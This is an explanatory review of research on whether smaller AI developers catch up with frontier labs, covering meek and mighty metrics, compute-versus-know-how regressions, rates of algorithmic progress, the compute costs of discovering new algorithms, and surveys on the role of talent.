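*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026) narrows the claim of the meek-models paper. The three researchers who wrote the earlier paper worked on this one with two colleagues. They show that convergence depends on the metric, meaning the curve that relates a measure of performance to effective compute. They assume only that the curve is smooth and never falls as compute rises.

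They call a metric P "meek" if, for any growth factors b > a > 1 and any starting compute C₀,

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

On some metrics, a developer whose effective compute grows faster ends up with no lasting advantage. All other metrics are called "mighty". The gap on a mighty metric can widen or settle at a constant size.

Their simplest theorem is that every metric with an upper bound is meek, because both developers' scores rise towards the same bound and the difference between them shrinks to zero. The theorem covers loss and percentage scores.

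A metric with no upper bound can still be meek if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Under a mild condition on how steadily the metric grows, it is meek exactly when P(C) ÷ log log C tends to zero. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are t × log b and t × log a, each plus a constant. The difference between them keeps growing, but their ratio settles at log b ÷ log a. Taking logarithms again turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so the gap in a metric equal to log log C settles at a constant size. Very few useful measures grow more slowly than this. Going from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP raises log log C by only 0.7, and raising it by another 0.7 requires reaching 10^80 FLOP.

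Many familiar meek metrics have a close relative that is mighty.

| Ability | Metric on which the gap closes | Related metric on which it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answering test questions | Percentage correct | "Nines" of reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) |
| Doing software tasks | Success rate on tasks of a fixed length | Longest task completed at a fixed success rate |
| Playing a game without draws | Win rate against a fixed opponent | Playing strength, which sets the odds of winning |

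Reliability is one case where the same results can support both readings. The error rate falls as a power of compute, so the number of nines in the success rate rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. If errors in the worked example shrink in proportion to loss above the floor, the frontier developer halves its errors about every 1.8 years and the follower every 3.2 years. Both approach 100 per cent reliability, but the ratio of the follower's errors to the frontier developer's keeps growing.

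Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice with two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the code every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right. The success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so over time this engineer has less and less reason to pay for the most expensive model. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. Task length has no upper limit, so this engineer keeps benefiting from more compute.

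Their projection for these engineers starts from the task lengths that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has measured. It assumes that the length of task frontier models complete half the time doubles every seven months, and that a fixed-budget developer who started level with GPT-4 in March 2023 moves along the same path at 55 per cent of the speed. Under these assumptions, the frontier's lead on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls below three points by 2033. On the same trend, the frontier model by then completes tasks that take a person 14,000 hours, while the follower's model completes tasks that take 67. Fogelson and colleagues present this as a stylised illustration, so the 14,000 hours is not a forecast.

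The theorems describe what happens eventually but don't predict when. Gaps on meek metrics rise before they fall, so for some years the data may not show whether an ability is meek or mighty.

### Dangerous thresholds and contests

Some dangerous capabilities do most of their harm once a model crosses a fixed threshold, and improvement beyond it adds comparatively little. Fogelson and colleagues give examples such as reliably reproducing a known software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Developers with a fixed budget will eventually cross any such threshold if chips and methods keep improving and those developers benefit from the improvements.

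The lag, rather than the gap in loss, determines how long the frontier developer has a threshold capability before the follower does. In the worked example, if the frontier developer crosses the threshold in year three, the follower crosses it 2.3 years later. If the frontier developer crosses in year five, the follower takes 3.8 years, even though the gap in loss is already shrinking by then. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which large developers have a large advantage over everyone else. For a threshold capability, this window can keep getting longer after the advantage in loss has peaked, but it eventually closes for each capability.

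Other harms depend on who wins a contest, and the ratio of the two sides' compute may then matter more than the absolute level of either. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) trained programs to play Hex, in which players race to connect opposite sides of a board. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. This is roughly the win rate expected if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. If that rule held in the worked example, the frontier developer would win 75 per cent of games against the follower after one year, 90 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three. The follower would lose more often each year even though its play kept improving.

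Computer security can fall on either side of this distinction. An organisation that never updates its old software is like a human chess champion, whom a program on a cheap phone can now beat. Attackers need only reach a fixed level of capability, and eventually many will. An organisation that uses a frontier model to find and fix its security flaws is in something more like a contest, and a lead in compute may keep protecting it.

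The comparison with Hex assumes that attackers and defenders are playing the same game. Fogelson and colleagues point out that one kind of model may help attackers find flaws while another helps defenders write patches, so a single scale need not measure both offence and defence. Biology may be worse for the defender. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. In that case, a defender with a hundred times the attacker's compute would be much better at predicting proteins but still could not easily stop the attack.

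### What the models leave out

All these models assume that methods improve equally for every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the study that found larger savings in larger training runs, suggests that small developers gain less. It estimates that at 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 over a decade. That is less than the 32-fold gain from hardware, and far below an earlier estimate, for models in general, of 22,000-fold over 11 years. In the worked example, the lag of a developer who gained only 20-fold a decade from algorithms would grow by about three years per year. This case is extreme, because 10^16 FLOP costs about ten cents at the price Gundlach and colleagues assume. A real small developer would fall somewhere between this case and equal improvement.

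*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and calls the simple product of algorithms and compute misspecified. In the alternative it considers, a better algorithm raises capability only while the developer has enough training compute to use it. Fogelson and colleagues reply, in effect, that their classification still holds if methods merely favour scale, because the effect is the same as faster growth in the leader's investment. The lag would be longer, but bounded metrics would still converge. Secrecy about methods would also slow followers, but convergence would still happen eventually as long as shared methods kept improving at all.

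Followers may also do better than the models assume. MIRI distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed for an already demonstrated capability falls. Catch-up can be quicker because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on a stronger model's output. Across MIRI's capability levels, the median is a 16-fold fall each year and the weighted average is about 60-fold. Commenters objected that individual results vary wildly and that later models may be better prepared for the tests. If the 16-fold figure is right, the follower's lag in the worked example grows by 0.35 years per year instead of 0.77; at 60-fold, it grows by 0.25. Catch-up at either rate would more than halve the lag at any date, but a developer whose budget never grew would still fall further behind.

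Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation does not apply to a follower who downloads, rents or steals a finished model. That follower's wait depends on a developer's decision to offer access or on a security failure, not on the ratio of training budgets.

Anyone who obtains a released or stolen model still has to pay to run it, but the cost falls quickly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware and better methods together increase the size of model a user can run at a fixed price per token ninefold each year. A model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much compute to train, since it would also train on ten times as much text. A user with a fixed budget therefore catches up with the best available model much faster by running other people's models than by training new ones, and catches up fully once they can afford to run that model.

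Finally, the loss floor arises when a model learns to predict a fixed body of human text, because there is only so much in that text to learn. Developers now also train models on data generated by other models and by trial and error on tasks. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their argument applies to these methods, since they can teach a model skills that no human text contains.

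## Regressions that separate compute from know-how

Some developers have better methods than others, although the mathematical models assume that all are equally good, and a regression on released language models can estimate how much the differences matter. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of the variation in test scores came from training compute, how much from progress that every developer could use, and how much from know-how particular to one company.

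The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built it because the best models were all scoring 86 to 87 per cent on the original. It has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, including law, physics and engineering, and most questions have ten answer choices instead of four. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the older GPT-4 Turbo by one point on MMLU and by nine on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues adjust the scores so that random guessing earns zero.

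### The regression

The equation is

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + period + company + residual

Here y is the adjusted score and C is training compute, calculated as 6 × N × D. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which suits test scores because it has no upper limit, while a percentage gets harder to raise as it nears 100.

The compute term stands for scaling. The period term takes one value for each of three release periods and stands for shared progress, such as published methods. The company term takes one value for each of ten major developers, with the rest grouped by size. It stands for the "secret sauce", which includes private training recipes, good datasets, skilled engineers and the use of stronger models as teachers. The residual covers anything else that sets a model apart, such as a specialism or a lucky experiment.

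The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. That would raise a model's score from 50 per cent (odds of 1 to 1) to about 69 per cent (2.2 to 1), but from 90 per cent to only 95.

Dividing any other effect by β converts it into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ β)

The period effect for the last nine months of the sample is 0.69 relative to the first year, which means that a developer in the first year needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score as one in the last nine months.

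### Results at the frontier and below it

Mertens and colleagues compare the top-scoring models in the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compare two models that narrowly pass a low threshold, an adjusted score of 15 per cent. Google's Flan-UL2 was the first to pass it, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later passed it with the least compute of any major developer's model. The table gives each term's contribution to the change in log-odds.

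| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B (30%) to GPT-4.5 (85%) | Flan-UL2 (17%) to Minitron 4B (18%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, training compute grew about 5,000-fold, which is enough by itself to account for more than the whole improvement. GPT-4.5 also performed worse relative to its compute than OpenAI's other models did, which explains the −1.3. By this method, compute accounts for 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's score and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's.

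Below the frontier, the compute needed to score above 15 per cent fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company know-how contributing about equally. The fall is close to 8,000-fold if small developers are included. The most efficient companies needed up to 61 times less compute than small developers to reach the same score. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

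The pattern is similar on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Compute accounts for about three-quarters of the top score in both periods, and the gap within companies is 186-fold.

### Why a 14 per cent company effect fits with 88 per cent for compute

The study also reports that company effects explain 14 to 18 per cent of performance differences. That much room for know-how is consistent with compute explaining 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier, because the percentages measure different things. The company figure is a share of the variation among all the models, while the 88 per cent is compute's share of a single model's score. To calculate the company figure, Mertens and colleagues add the terms to the regression in every possible order and average how much each one improves the fit. In the main sample, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation, company 14 per cent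 and shared progress about 7 per cent, leaving 47 per cent unexplained.

Suppose two companies each use 1,000 times as much compute as an early model did, and one company's methods are three times as efficient as the other's. Compute adds 2.4 to the log-odds of both, and better methods add 0.4 for one. Compute accounts for most of each company's score but none of the difference between them. Among rivals with similar numbers of chips, know-how can determine who leads, even though none could have reached the frontier without the chips.

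The 88 per cent figure also depends on the baseline from which compute's contribution is measured. The published coefficients reproduce both frontier percentages if the baseline is about 10^18 FLOP, a tiny training run. A baseline of 10^21 FLOP would give about 62 per cent for Llama 2 70B and 84 per cent for GPT-4.5. The changes in log-odds are the better guide because they do not depend on the baseline.

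### How fast methods improve

The best-known earlier estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on how well each predicted standard collections of text, and adapted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss:

L = A ÷ (N × e^(at))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is time in years. Better methods have the same effect as enlarging the model by a constant percentage each year (a) and the dataset by another (b). The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold improvement per year. Even so, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the gains in performance to more compute and the rest to algorithms. The conference version, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gives a wide interval for the halving time, from 2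 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly improvement of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold.

Mertens and colleagues' 7.5-fold gain is equivalent to about 3.5-fold a year, close to the earlier figure. But the estimated effects for their second and third periods are almost the same (0.70 and 0.69), so the regression shows no shared progress after mid-2024. This makes it unwise to treat 3.5-fold as a steady annual rate.

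Later estimates from released models tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's review, the paper's main approach gives an estimate of sixfold a year, and two other analyses of the data give tenfold and twentyfold.

Experiments give lower figures. The revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 estimate. Most of the 3,360-fold gain comes from two changes that help more at larger scale. If newer methods favour scale, β should have risen over time. It rose from 0.64 to 0.80 in Mertens and colleagues' data, but an increase of that size could easily be due to chance.

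Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes another experiment, which tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. The experimenters trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it only 1.57-fold a year, partly because such small runs miss any gain that needs scale.

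The later work leaves the speed of algorithmic progress uncertain but changes the explanation for it. Much of what Ho and colleagues measured as algorithmic progress probably came from better data and from running a few good designs at larger scale. A developer with few chips can download a better public dataset but lacks the compute to benefit from scale.

All the estimates from released models measure progress as the improvement that compute does not explain, much as economists measure productivity growth, so an error in accounting for compute also distorts the estimate of how much methods improved. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 model treats all developers as having equally good methods in any given year. If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes the effect of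 those methods to the data and underestimates progress. If better methods let developers use less data, it overestimates progress.

Whitfill suspects that the 2024 regression overestimates the rate of improvement. It put the exponent on data at about 0.04, while experiments that hold methods fixed put it at about 0.37. The regression therefore understates the effect of extra data and attributes too much improvement to the passage of time. On a first pass, this overstates the growth rate about ninefold, and correcting for it would reduce a threefold annual improvement to one of about 13 per cent. Whitfill warns that the two exponents may differ for other reasons, so the gap is better treated as a sign that the estimate is fragile than as a basis for correcting it.

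### Errors in the compute figures

The frontier result depends on how much compute closed models used, which their developers rarely disclose. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks language models, and acknowledge that these are very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model. Even a difference this large has a limited effect on the result, because the regression uses the logarithm of compute. If GPT-4.5 used only as much as Grok 4, compute would still account for 2.2 of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds.

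The 5,000-fold growth is more misleading, because it measures the compute gap between a weak model and a strong one rather than how quickly the frontier moved. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the sample's first period, but OpenAI had released GPT-4, a better model, four months earlier. At the usual fivefold a year, frontier training compute would have grown only 13-fold between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Much of the 5,000-fold increase comes from comparing an open model with a far more expensive closed one, and from any error in the GPT-4.5 estimate.

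As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 estimates and report that compute remained the main source of frontier gains. The top model in this version is DeepSeek's V3, whose training compute they put at 10^25.8 FLOP. That is about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which includes the training of V3. Their figure matches the 6 × N × D rule applied to all 671 billion of V3's parameters, but V3 uses only 37 billion of them on each token. The correct figure is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, only four times the compute used for Llama 2 70B. With β at 0.79, that fourfold increase would explain about a quarter of V3's improvement over that model.

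This seriously weakens the claim that compute dominates at the frontier. The claim now rests largely on closed models whose compute outsiders have guessed, while the best open model in the sample seems to have gained more from know-how, in the study's broad sense, than from scale. The study also estimates that DeepSeek used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and correcting the error would probably raise that figure considerably.

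Compute also seems to matter less among larger models. Mertens and colleagues estimate a β of 0.47 for the larger half of the major developers' models, compared with 1.10 for the smaller half. At 0.47, ten times the compute moves a score of 50 per cent to about 61 per cent instead of 69. Compute then accounts for about 1.7 points of the 2.5-point rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 rather than all of it, though it is still the largest contributor. The lower figure comes from only 61 models, and may reflect diminishing returns or just errors in the compute estimates, which tend to pull such a coefficient towards zero.

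### Reinforcement learning

The 6 × N × D rule counts the compute used for training on text but not for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore left out ten reasoning models, including o1. When these models are included, compute explains less of the progress at the frontier but remains the largest factor.

The omission matters more for models released after the sample ends. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models only through further training, including much more reinforcement learning. That training used a great deal of compute, but the regression would assign all of these models nearly the same amount and count their improvement as know-how, thus underestimating the role of compute.

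Compute's estimated share of progress is smaller when progress is measured by METR's task lengths than in the frontier comparison. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 per cent of the growth in task length and that increased compute accounts for the rest. Tadepalli uses a range of 31 to 71 per cent for the algorithmic share, so either contribution could be the larger.

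### Companies with both compute and talent

A company that can afford more chips can usually afford better engineers too. The company term corrects for part of this by removing any advantage that a company has in all its models. But it works poorly for the companies that matter most at the frontier. All the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the sample fall in the larger half, so the regression has little basis for separating the effect of their talent from the effect of their compute.

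OpenAI's company effect corresponds to a roughly tenfold advantage in efficiency over small developers, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a fifth of their efficiency to more than 500 times it. The intervals for Anthropic and xAI are similarly wide. The study provides good evidence that some companies have an efficiency advantage of their own, but almost no evidence of how large any such advantage is at the leading American companies.

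A fixed company term doesn't capture improvement over time either. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, so its know-how probably grew along with its compute. If a company also saves its best methods for its largest training runs, the regression will count some of the engineers' contribution as an effect of compute.

Some know-how is the ability to use more compute. Dwarkesh argues that better model designs helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, rather than by reducing the number of operations needed. A regression attributes the resulting gain to scaling. A rival with as many chips as OpenAI but no engineers who can keep such a run stable would score lower than the compute term predicts.

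### Efficiency borrowed from larger models

Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest efficiency advantages in the study, both about 60-fold, and both used larger models to train smaller ones. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by stronger models. Wang and colleagues found that a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi model scored 46 per cent on MMLU-Pro, against 38 per cent for Llama 2 70B, and suggest that high-quality educational data may be the reason. Mertens and colleagues include teacher models in their definition of secret sauce, but the compute they record for a small model excludes the compute used to train its teacher.

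The 50-fold fall below the frontier leaves out the compute used to train the larger model behind Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly six times as much as Flan-UL2. If that run is counted, the compute used to reach a score of 15 per cent rose.

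The saving was real for Nvidia because it already had the larger model. Distillation could offer a similar saving to a company that can download a strong model or buy its answers. But a developer without access to other people's models would have to train the teacher model too, so the 50-fold figure greatly overstates what it could save in reaching the same score.

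## How much compute it takes to discover better algorithms

The regressions treat know-how and compute as separate inputs, but researchers usually need chips to test whether an idea works. If better algorithms come mainly from running many experiments, a limit on chips also slows the growth of know-how, and a developer with little compute falls behind on both. If a few researchers with a small cluster can find better algorithms, algorithms will keep improving even where chips are scarce.

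### What the published experiments cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those the models inherited from their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, went back to the paper that introduced it and added up the FLOP used to train all the models for that paper. He also recorded the researchers' hardware capacity, meaning the total operations per second their chips could perform.

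The two measures can differ greatly. A method for splitting a model across hundreds of chips leaves the arithmetic unchanged, so researchers can check it with a few training steps, but they need hundreds of chips to do so. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, yet one of those nine needed the equivalent of nearly 500 Nvidia H100 chips.

The table shows some of Barnett's figures. The last column converts them into rental costs, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at a quarter of its peak speed.

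| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the published experiments | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | $90 |
| Rotary position embedding, a way to represent word order | 2021 | 1 × 10^20 | $200 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run the attention operation | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | $1,400 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | $240,000 |
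| Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's memory-saving design | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | $350,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | $870,000 |

Excluding the negligible cases, the FLOP per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware capacity roughly doubled each year. Both grew faster than chip performance per dollar, so researchers were spending more money as well as buying better chips, and a group with a fixed budget can afford fewer such experiments each year. Frontier training compute grew faster still, at about fivefold a year, so these experiments use a shrinking fraction of the compute of a frontier training run.

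### What a cap would have stopped

Barnett then considered two limits on compute, each of which would have ruled out about half of the 36 innovations. The first capped compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which took less than a hundredth of the compute of GPT-3. The second capped hardware at eight H100s, which fit in a single server.

Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, because those states already have enough hardware for this kind of research. But on current trends, the median innovation in 2028 would use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and he thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

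The test exaggerates the effect of a cap in one respect. Researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and keep their chips busy for longer. They might also turn to methods that take less compute to develop. The published figures show how much compute researchers used, which may be far more than they needed.

In another respect, the test understates the effect of caps, because it averages over a decade in which experiments came to use much more compute. In Barnett's catalogue, a cap of 10^21 FLOP (a little over $2,000 of rented compute) would have allowed half of the 36 innovations, but none of the eight from 2024. A cap at GPT-3's training compute would have blocked only one.

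The hardware result is less reliable than the result for total operations. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 innovations, and those without figures include 10 of the 12 that used more than 10^22 FLOP. A hardware cap also slows large experiments without preventing them. Eight H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed would need about 20 months to repeat the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues, and about six years to repeat those for multi-token prediction.

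DeepSeek's record supports Barnett's view of export controls, at least up to 2024. The company itself developed five of the 17 innovations he lists for V3. The published experiments for all five used a total of about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used to train V3.

### Methods that pay only at large scale

The catalogue gives every innovation equal weight, although some save far more compute than others and some save much more in large models than in small ones. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separate "compute-independent" methods, which help about equally at every scale, from "compute-dependent" methods, which do little or even harm in small models and pay off in large ones. They measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain:

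gain = C_b ÷ C_e

C_b is the compute the older method needs to reach a given level of performance, and C_e is the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute, and a gain below 1 means it needs more than the older method.

Estimates from published results put the gain from the Transformer at 20 to 50, and the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, at 7 to 11. Both are classed as compute-dependent. Rotary position embedding and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a stable range, each gave about 1.7 and are classed as compute-independent.

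They then trained small copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding different methods to the same baseline.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

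The last two methods simplify the attention operation, and Sanderson and colleagues class them as compute-dependent. Both wasted compute in the smaller model and neither saved nor wasted much in the larger one. A researcher with only enough compute for the smaller model might have discarded them.

The experiment is good evidence that research using little compute can find real savings, but much weaker evidence for the two categories. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. The larger model's figures for multi-query and sparse attention also look wrong, because both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. The experiment covered only two model sizes, neither trained to completion, so these trends can't safely be extended to a frontier model.

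*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* covers a wider range of sizes, though its largest model has only 29 million parameters. It compares a modern Transformer with one that lacks most of the refinements made since 2017, and the two improve with scale at nearly the same rate. The refinements therefore seem to give about the same small benefit at every size tested. Most cut the compute needed by less than half on their own, and together they saved less than their separate gains would suggest.

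The paper's 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is roughly the product of three parts:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6

Switching from the older LSTM design to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352 to the gain, Hoffmann and colleagues' rule contributes a factor of 3.7, and the other innovations contribute a factor of 2.6. The first two depend on scale and together make up 88 per cent of the gain, measured logarithmically. The factor of 352 is extrapolated from small models and might be smaller if the LSTM were better tuned.

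If these estimates are roughly right, the most valuable innovation in Barnett's catalogue was also one of those that took the least compute to demonstrate. The Transformer's inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips. The design already beat its rivals at that scale, so other researchers had reason to adopt it long before anyone knew how much it would help a model like GPT-4. Even a very strict cap on compute would not have stopped this discovery, though it would have prevented anyone from getting most of the benefit.

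Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, by contrast, took about 10^23 FLOP to discover. It corrected Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken preference for larger models, which later research traced partly to the small size of their experiments. Under a cap of 10^21 FLOP, researchers would still have had the Transformer, but they might have kept training models that were too large for their compute budgets.

Extra compute can also look like new knowledge. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using more compute each time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that the model's efficiency would rise by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The developer would have discovered no new algorithm, and limiting its compute would end the apparent progress.

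### The cost of the search

Researchers usually publish only the experiments that worked. Barnett acknowledges that his figures leave out failed attempts, the earlier research that each innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale. They also leave out anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret.

Using company accounts, Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only 10 to 23 per cent of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. The top figure is for MiniMax, and it falls to about 12 per cent if one video model, Hailuo 02, is excluded.

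These percentages are rough. Epoch AI based the OpenAI estimate on press reports of documents shown to investors, and had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. The documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of FLOP is probably smaller than their share of spending. Even so, all three companies seem to have spent several times as much on other research and development as on final runs.

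These shares suggest that DeepSeek published only a small part of its search for better algorithms. If it divided its budget as the other three companies did, it spent three to nine times the cost of V3's final run on other research and development. The published experiments for its five innovations would account for only about 2 to 5 per cent of that. This comparison mixes dollars with FLOP, and some of the remaining spending was unrelated to algorithms, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

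Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described the process in a 2025 interview that Sanderson and colleagues quote. Google's researchers look at many ideas, keep those that work at small scale, try them at medium scale, and take the survivors into larger experiments. The total cost is

n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + n₃c₃

where n is the number of ideas tested at each stage and c is the compute per test. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas at 10^19 FLOP each, 100 at 10^21 and ten at 10^23. The stages cost 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, so the ten largest tests take 90 per cent of the compute. A limit of 10^21 FLOP per test would save nearly all of that, and would leave the company with ten promising ideas and no way to tell which of them work at full scale.

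Barnett's results and the company accounts are therefore compatible. His catalogue shows that a small team can often find a good method with few chips. But a company that wants a steady supply of methods it can trust in a very expensive training run also needs compute for failed experiments and large tests. Barnett has good evidence that a cap would not stop discovery, but much weaker evidence that it would barely change the pace.

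A follower can avoid using much of this compute if it learns which ideas worked. In the example, a company that knows the winning method can skip the other nine large tests. In practice, followers seem to save less than that. Epoch AI points out that spending by MiniMax and Z.ai suggests they still need to do their own research, even with ideas from the leading companies. Public information rarely includes every detail, and a method that works in one company's model may need adjusting for another's.

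### Whether talent matters more

Many researchers say that people are scarcer than chips. *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023) reports a survey of AI researchers in the United States by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same survey in more detail. Ninety per cent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute.

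How to interpret the survey depends heavily on who answered it. The researchers listed about 31,000 people, most of them authors of papers in leading journals and conferences, plus some industry staff found through LinkedIn. Only 533 responded, and 123 of them did not finish. Of those who finished, 67 per cent worked in universities and 29 per cent in industry. Many worked on robotics or computer vision rather than language models, and they answered in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out.

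Researchers also choose projects they have the means to carry out. One respondent described deliberately picking work that a lack of compute would not block. Someone who does this can truthfully report no shortage while doing no frontier research. The respondents who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough of it, and Gelles and colleagues accept that compute constrains work on large general-purpose models. Their main result describes the average AI researcher, who was not trying to build such a model.

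Respondents to the same survey answered differently when asked about the whole field. Fifty-nine per cent strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the previous decade, the highest figure for any factor, and 31 per cent strongly agreed that better algorithms had. For the next decade the order reversed, with 40 per cent for compute and 53 per cent for algorithms.

A larger 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked how much slower progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each input or, for compute, if costs had fallen half as far. Respondents thought the smaller fall in compute costs would have slowed progress the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least. But the differences between inputs were modest, and so many people answered 0 or 100 per cent that some had probably misunderstood the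 question. Neither survey shows what limits the few hundred people who design frontier training runs.

Talented researchers mostly work where the chips are, so it is hard to separate the effects of talent and compute. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. It also notes that Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This doesn't prove that the discoveries needed so much compute, since the experiments behind the Transformer were tiny. Companies with many chips also attract researchers who want to use them.

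Companies with little compute may have one advantage. A failed design wastes less compute in a small training run, so they can try unusual designs that a leading company might avoid. DeepSeek's memory-saving attention may be an example. Leading companies can then copy the designs that work, especially when the inventor publishes them.

AI models that do research themselves would weaken the distinction between talent and compute, because a company could use its chips to run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Companies with more compute could then extend their lead in knowledge even if their lead in chips stopped growing.

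## How far followers lag behind, and how much less compute they have

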